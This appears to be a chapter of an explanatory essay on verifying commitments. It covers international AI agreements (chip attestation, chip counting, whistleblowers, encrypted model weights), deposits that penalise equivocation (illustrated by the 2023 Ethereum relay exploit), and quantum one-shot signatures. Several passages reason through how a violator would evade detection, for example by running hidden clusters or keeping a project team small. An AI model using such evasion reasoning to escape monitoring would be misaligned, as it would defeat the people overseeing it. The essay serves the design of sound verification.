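Governments would face this problem if they agreed to limit AI development. A state could attest every training run in its official data centres while running a forbidden one in a bunker. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules for activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. They divide the checking into four tasks. Attestation could help with most of them, through chips that sign a record of how they produced each model or output:

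| What the other state needs to know | Could signed records from the chips establish it? |
|---|---|
| Whether declared computers did the declared work | Yes |
| Whether the declared models, data and code follow the rules | Yes |
| Whether declared computers also did undeclared work | Yes, if the chips can't skip or delete a record |
| Whether undeclared computers exist | No |

These answers assume secure chips, but Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current chips are robust enough. In 2023, Shavit discussed rerunning random segments of a training run as a check, but this works only for runs that the state has declared.

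The gap in the last row weakens the whole system. Baker and colleagues observe that a rational violator will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so the system is about as good as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations in declared data centres and 10% of those in hidden ones, the violator will build a hidden one. The detection probability d is then 10%, far below the one half that the dataset swap required.

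To find hidden computers, Baker and colleagues would count chips. Electricity has too many other uses, and stored data and algorithms take up too little space. Inspectors could check the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from the factory to their destruction. If a fraction f of the chips has gone missing, a sample of n includes at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. If a state had diverted 4,000 of these, enough for a large cluster by their definition, inspectors would have to ask to see about 3,000 chips to have a 95% chance of finding one missing. That seems manageable. Chips that left the factory before tracking began are harder to check because inspectors have no complete list to sample from.

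Chips could also be designed to stop working unless the other side regularly renews their licence. A hidden cluster of such chips would soon be useless, so the restriction would also reach undeclared computers. This requires chips that their owner can't tamper with, and it again misses older ones. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a similar idea in Daniel Kokotajlo's plan for a deal between the United States and China. If the deal broke down, each side could use kill switches to destroy the other's computing hardware dating from after the deal.

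Other evidence comes from people, and Baker and colleagues suggest gathering it through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary espionage. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a secret project, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. With ten people it would be under 10%, so a violator would keep the group small and choose its members carefully. Automated research makes it easier to keep the group small because a project needs fewer people.

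According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), states can detect large facilities from a distance, along with unusual patterns in energy use, hardware imports and payments. They are much less likely to detect software violations or determined concealment. On-site inspectors would do better, but the inspected state has to let them in.

Little of this helps firm B. Adapting an existing model to one dataset might take eight rented chips for a weekend, and methods designed to detect thousands of chips running for months would miss it. Firm B could borrow the cheaper measures, such as a right to interview firm A's engineers or a reward for anyone who reports a breach. These would raise d somewhat, though only a few engineers would need to know about the breach.

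### Copied weights

A promise to run a model only under certain conditions is even harder to check, because a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that can be copied. A model with a trillion one-byte weights fits on a one-terabyte drive, and running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that it is difficult to verify anything about every running instance of a model. The most promising approach it identifies is to keep the weights in a few monitored places, secured even against the developer's own staff. Baker and colleagues mention encrypting every copy so that only monitored chips can decrypt it. An attested instance could then belong to a known set, because any copy outside the set would be unreadable.

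Nobody can show that the developer kept no earlier copy of the model, so monitoring would have to begin before training does. The same problem arises with a key made outside the enclave. If the model already exists, the other side must rely instead on evidence about computers and people.

### Promises that need no proof of absence

Many useful promises avoid the problem because they concern only what happens inside the channel. Small changes in wording can move a promise from one side to the other:

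| Firm A's promise | Can firm A break it without the attested program? | What firm B needs besides the quote |
|---|---|---|
| To pay €10,000 from a locked account | Only by preventing the payment | Evidence of the balance, of who can use the account, and that the program will keep running |
| To spend at most €10,000 from that account | No | Evidence of who can use the account |
| To spend at most €10,000 on advertising | Yes, from another account | An audit of all firm A's spending |
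| To train one particular model only on listed data | No, if firm B accepts only a model with a signed training record | The training record |
| To train no other model on firm B's data | Yes | Evidence about every computer and copy firm A has |
| Not to attack firm B's network | Yes | Defences, or a way to trace and punish an attack |

A signed record can show how firm A produced one model, but no number of such records can show that firm A produced nothing else. Baker and colleagues similarly note that some of their four checks become simpler or unnecessary if a state wants to verify only how another state used its computers, not what it refrained from doing.

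Firm B could have used this before the swap by keeping its file in an enclave whose code both firms had read and letting firm A send questions to it. Firm A would never have held the file, so firm B would not have had to search for copies. Firm A could still collect thousands of answers over time and train on them. To prevent this, the code would have to limit how many questions firm A may ask and how much each answer reveals, and firm A would pay less for data it can't fully use.

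## Deposits and single-use keys as answers to contradictory acts

Firm C doesn't have to search for hidden computers to rely on a promise that one key will sign only one exclusive licence. But two instances that hold the key, or one instance that firm A restarts from an old state, can still give firms B and C a valid licence each. This is equivocation, which means making two contradictory statements or acts under one identity and showing each to a different party. The buyers could make equivocation expensive for firm A, or insist on a key that can sign only once.

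### Two signatures as proof

Equivocation leaves evidence, because if firms B and C compare their licences, anyone with firm A's public key can check that it signed both. Nobody has to find the second instance or know whether firm A used a clone, an old saved state or an employee with a copy of the key.

Evidence costs firm A nothing unless a penalty follows. Ruffing, Kate and Schröder, in *Liar, Liar, Coins on Fire!* (2015), designed a Bitcoin deposit that firm A would lose automatically:

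1. Firm A pays money into a deposit with an expiry date. Until that date, spending it takes both firm A's secret key and the key of a beneficiary named in advance. Afterwards firm A's key is enough.
2. With each licence, firm A issues an "accountable assertion", a piece of data that ties a statement ("the licence goes to firm B") to a context ("the exclusive licence for this dataset").
3. Two different statements in the same context allow anyone who has both to compute firm A's secret key.
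4. The buyers send that key to the beneficiary, who adds its own signature and takes the money.

Simple algebra makes step 3 work. Let α be firm A's secret key and h another secret number, fixed for the context. To assert a statement whose number is x, firm A publishes the r that solves

x + αr = h.

Buyers can check r against public values derived from α and h, without learning either secret. Suppose α = 3 and h = 10. If firm B's licence has x = 1, then r = 3. A buyer who sees only this has one equation with two unknowns. If firm A also signs for firm C, with x = 4, then r = 2, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

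α = (1 − 4)/(2 − 3) = 3.

The real scheme uses enormous numbers and a tree of such equations, so that one key can cover many contexts.

The expiry date stops firm A from withdrawing the money just before cheating. But if a second licence surfaces after firm A has withdrawn the deposit, firm A loses nothing. A beneficiary who is a friend of firm A could also hand the money back, so Ruffing and colleagues offer a version without a named beneficiary. In that version, nobody can take the money before the expiry date, and after that anyone with the key can try. The Bitcoin miner who adds the next block has a strong incentive to take the money itself, and firm A can't know in advance which miner that will be.

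None of this requires an enclave. A contradictory licence puts the deposit at risk whichever program or employee signed it, so the deposit covers some of the other copies that an attestation quote leaves out. An honest firm A might also lose its deposit by accident, for example if two replicas accept offers at the same moment or if it restores a backup after a crash. This risk gives the seller its own reason to want a reliable counter.

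### The substitution game with a deposit

Suppose that in the dataset swap firm A loses a deposit L whenever firm B detects a substitution before noon, which happens with probability d. Substituting another program earns firm A 5 if firm B misses it and 1 − L if firm B catches it:

5(1 − d) + (1 − L)d = 5 − 4d − Ld.

Honouring the attested program earns 3, so it is at least as good when

d ≥ 2/(4 + L).

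With no deposit this is the original threshold of one half. With L = 16 it falls to one tenth.

With a deposit, the prospect of discovery after noon can also help deter substitution, because firm A can still lose the deposit. Suppose firm B cannot notice the substitution before noon, and let e be the probability that it can prove the substitution afterwards. Substituting then earns firm A 5 − Le, so firm A does at least as well by honouring its program when e ≥ 2/L.

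| Deposit L | Detection needed before noon | Proof needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | No rate is enough |
| 4 | 25% | 50% |
| 16 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 36 | 5% | 5.6% |

Sun and colleagues suggest the same remedy for two cars at a junction, where a signal tells one driver to stop and the other to proceed with caution. The second driver gets a payoff of 6 by obeying and 7 by driving fast. A credible commitment to destroy more than 1 unit of payoff after any disobedience makes obeying the better choice. Disobedience always triggers the loss in this example, so the deposit only has to exceed the gain from cheating. It has to be larger when detection is uncertain.

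### Breaches that leave no proof

Under the formula, detecting a breach releases the deposit, but firm B may detect a breach it can't prove. For example, a script that sends unsigned junk contradicts nothing firm A has signed. If the agent signed a hash of the real file in advance, firm B could show that the junk doesn't match, but not that firm A sent the junk or that the real file never arrived. Someone would have to judge the dispute, and both firms would have to trust that judge with the deposit.

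Firm A can also avoid the penalty by using a second selling key, because it never uses the same key for contradictory acts. Even if the buyers require a deposit for each key, firm A gets both deposits back, so the buyers still need a register that lists one valid key per dataset.

### Gains larger than the deposit

Suppose firm A deposits €200,000 and could sell a second licence for €55,000. Selling it gains the firm nothing on average if there is at least a 27.5% chance that both licences are discovered before the deposit expires. At 8% a year, locking up the deposit for 30 days costs about €1,300, which an honest seller might accept.

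But firm A can lose the deposit only once. Ten extra licences would bring in €550,000, so firm A would profit from cheating even if it were certain to be caught. To choose a safe deposit, the buyers have to estimate how much firm A could sell before anyone compares signatures.

Ethereum's validators, who propose blocks of transactions and vote on them, put up deposits of this kind, called stakes. *Part 2*, the technical overview in an online book about Ethereum, lists the offences for which a validator loses its place in the network and a significant part of its stake. All are forms of equivocation, such as proposing two different blocks at the same height.

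In April 2023 an Ethereum validator signed two contradictory block headers and made far more from doing so than it lost in the penalty. Under a system called mev-boost, validators sell the right to fill their blocks. A validator commits to a block by signing its header before seeing the transactions, which an intermediary called a relay then reveals. According to Flashbots' *Post mortem*, the validator signed a header with two fields set to zero. The network rejected the resulting block as invalid, but the relay revealed the transactions anyway. The validator then used them to build and sign a different block, taking about $20 million from several trading bots.

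The courts did not make up the difference. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports the acquittal of Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, whom prosecutors had accused of stealing $25 million in 12 seconds. Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, explains that the decision depended on the relay's bug, since the false header fields did not affect the relay's behavior. Firm C should therefore be careful about treating a lawsuit as a second deposit, even when it can prove exactly what firm A signed.

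Flashbots fixed this by having relays withhold the transactions unless they had successfully published the block. A participant in the discussion of *Why enshrine Proposer-Builder Separation?*, a proposal to build this market into Ethereum, acknowledged that the penalty might still be much smaller than the gain. Under the proposal, a committee of validators would refuse to support a block if they saw that it contradicted another. The cheat would lose part of its stake and get no block in return.

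Sun and colleagues cite the 2023 theft when they warn about relying on penalties. One cryptographic alternative is a short proof that a computation followed its program. A false result fails the proof's check, however much firm A would gain from it. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that such proofs made a neural network the size of GPT-2, an early language model, run 10 to 20 times slower. But the proof doesn't prevent two correct results, because firm A could run the same selling program once on firm B's offer and once on firm C's and get a valid proof each time.

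### Keys that can sign only once

A one-shot signature would rule out the second licence under the same key. Its signing key is a quantum state that signing uses up, while the public key and the signature are ordinary data that buyers can check on ordinary computers. Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, define such a scheme by four procedures:

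- **Setup:** a trusted party publishes parameters for everyone to use.
- **Key generation:** anyone with a quantum computer turns the parameters into a public key and a quantum signing key.
- **Signing:** the holder uses the signing key on one message of its choice and gets a signature.
- **Verification:** anyone checks the message and signature against the public key.

The security condition is that no efficient quantum attacker, given the parameters, has more than a negligible chance of producing one public key with valid signatures on two different messages, even if the attacker generates the keys itself. *Unclonable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (Shmueli and Zhandry, 2025) contrasts this with the older signature token, for which a trusted third party makes the signing key. Firm C needs the stronger condition because firm A, which it wants to restrain, would make the key. But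 firm A must not run the setup, because the parameters conceal a secret that would allow forgery.

### Why a second signature fails

In the recent constructions, each public key corresponds to a hidden set of strings. A toy version might have the set

{001, 010, 101, 110}.

A valid signature on the message 0 or 1 is any member that starts with that digit. The signing key is a quantum superposition of all four strings, and measuring it yields just one of them.

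To sign 1, firm A measures only the first digit. If the result is 0, it applies a correction that swaps the half of the set starting with 0 for the half starting with 1. It then measures the remaining digits, and the full string, say 101, is the signature.

The superposition is now gone, and firm A has only the string 101. The correction can't turn 101 into a signature on 0, because it needs the later digits to still be in superposition. Firm A would have to find 001 or 010 some other way. Guessing is easy with three digits, but Muraleedharan and colleagues' formulas give strings of 32,896 bits at a common security level, and almost no strings of that length belong to the set for a given public key.

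Firm A can't copy the signing key before using it either, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied. Generating the key again wouldn't help, because the public key comes from a random measurement outcome and would almost certainly be different.

### From the first proposal to working circuits

Amos, Georgiou, Kiayias and Zhandry introduced one-shot signatures in 2020. According to Muraleedharan and colleagues, the 2020 paper did not give an explicit construction of a hash function that the scheme required, and its security proof had a critical flaw.

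Huang and Vaikuntanathan (2026), in *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme*, credit Shmueli and Zhandry with the first construction, in 2025. It has two versions. One is secure without further assumptions in an idealised setting, where everyone can query certain functions but nobody can look inside them. The other replaces those functions with real programs and requires two assumptions:

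- Indistinguishability obfuscation has to be possible and to resist quantum computers. This technique scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that do the same thing. Here it lets buyers test whether a string belongs to the hidden set without learning the set.
- Learning with errors, a problem about solving linear equations that contain small mistakes, has to be hard even for quantum computers.

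Goldin and Morimae (2026), in *Quantum Key Exchange from Public Quantum Money*, still gave these as the assumptions for real-world schemes in November 2026.

Later work has mostly made the keys smaller. Let λ be the security level, meaning that an attack should take about 2^λ steps. Huang and Vaikuntanathan put the signing key of the first construction at around λ⁴ qubits and reduce it to around λ². In the idealised setting, Shmueli and Zhandry's later paper reduces it to around λ. For λ = 128, ignoring constant factors, these figures are 268 million, 16,384 and 128 qubits. *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (2026) shows how to make one-shot signatures that buyers can check with the ordinary verification procedure of an existing signature scheme, if that scheme meets a particular security condition.

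The size of the signing key matters because firm A would have to store it from the day it announces the public key until the day it signs. Quantum states decay quickly, and Shmueli and Zhandry expect long-term quantum memory to be among the hardest resources to build. If the key's quantum state decayed on day 4, an honest firm A could not sign on day 5.

Muraleedharan and colleagues, several of whom work for the quantum technology companies BTQ and QPerfect, have worked out the circuits in detail, but without the obfuscation needed for security. They judged in June 2026 that existing obfuscation methods still required far too much computation. Their design also leaves out a scrambling step to save qubits. This would help firm A, because an attacker can then get two signing keys for the same public key by running key generation twice on linked quantum inputs. The researchers suggest altering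 the circuit to block such inputs and discuss the limits of that repair.

### What a single-use key would settle

Suppose these obstacles are overcome, and the buyers agree that only a signature under one particular one-shot key makes a licence valid. Firm A could start twenty copies of its agent, but only one of them could have the signing key. The firm could restore its sales record to its state on Sunday, but it could not do the same with the key. Firm C would ask for a signature on a licence in firm C's name and pay when it received the signature. If firm A had already sold to firm B, it could not produce that signature.

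The buyers would not have to compare licences, so neither d nor the size of firm A's gain would matter any longer for this breach. They would not need a ledger of sales either. Muraleedharan and colleagues point out that ordinary computers need some shared record to enforce single use, whereas here a buyer only checks a signature against a public key.

An agent that signs many messages could name its next public key in each one. Since each key signs only once, the messages would form a single chain, and firm A could not give firm B one history and firm C another. This would provide much of what a monotonic counter provides, without a group of machines to keep the count.

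The signature would not show which program chose the message. Firm A's sales director could use the key as easily as the attested agent could. This would not matter if firm A had promised only to sell once, but if it had promised to sell to the highest bidder, or to cooperate with any program that cooperates in return, firm C would still need evidence that the attested program controlled the key. Like any other key, a one-shot key can't force firm A to sign, and firm A could use it to sign the hash of a junk file instead of a real one.

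Firm A could also make a fresh key. Huang and Vaikuntanathan's scheme lets anyone generate a new pair from the public parameters, without tying up capital as a second deposit would. Muraleedharan and colleagues' main application, delegation, has the same gap. In their protocol, Alice uses an ordinary signature to authorise Bob's one-shot key. Bob can then sign only one message on her behalf, but Alice can authorise as many one-shot keys as she likes. In the licence sale, firm A is Alice, so the buyers would still need the register, though only to identify the key and not to record each sale.

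In an encryption scheme that Goldin and Morimae build from one-shot signatures, the receiver can publish a certificate proving that it has given up the power to issue new encryption keys under its verification key. Anyone can check the certificate on an ordinary computer. It covers only that verification key, so the receiver can still set up another.
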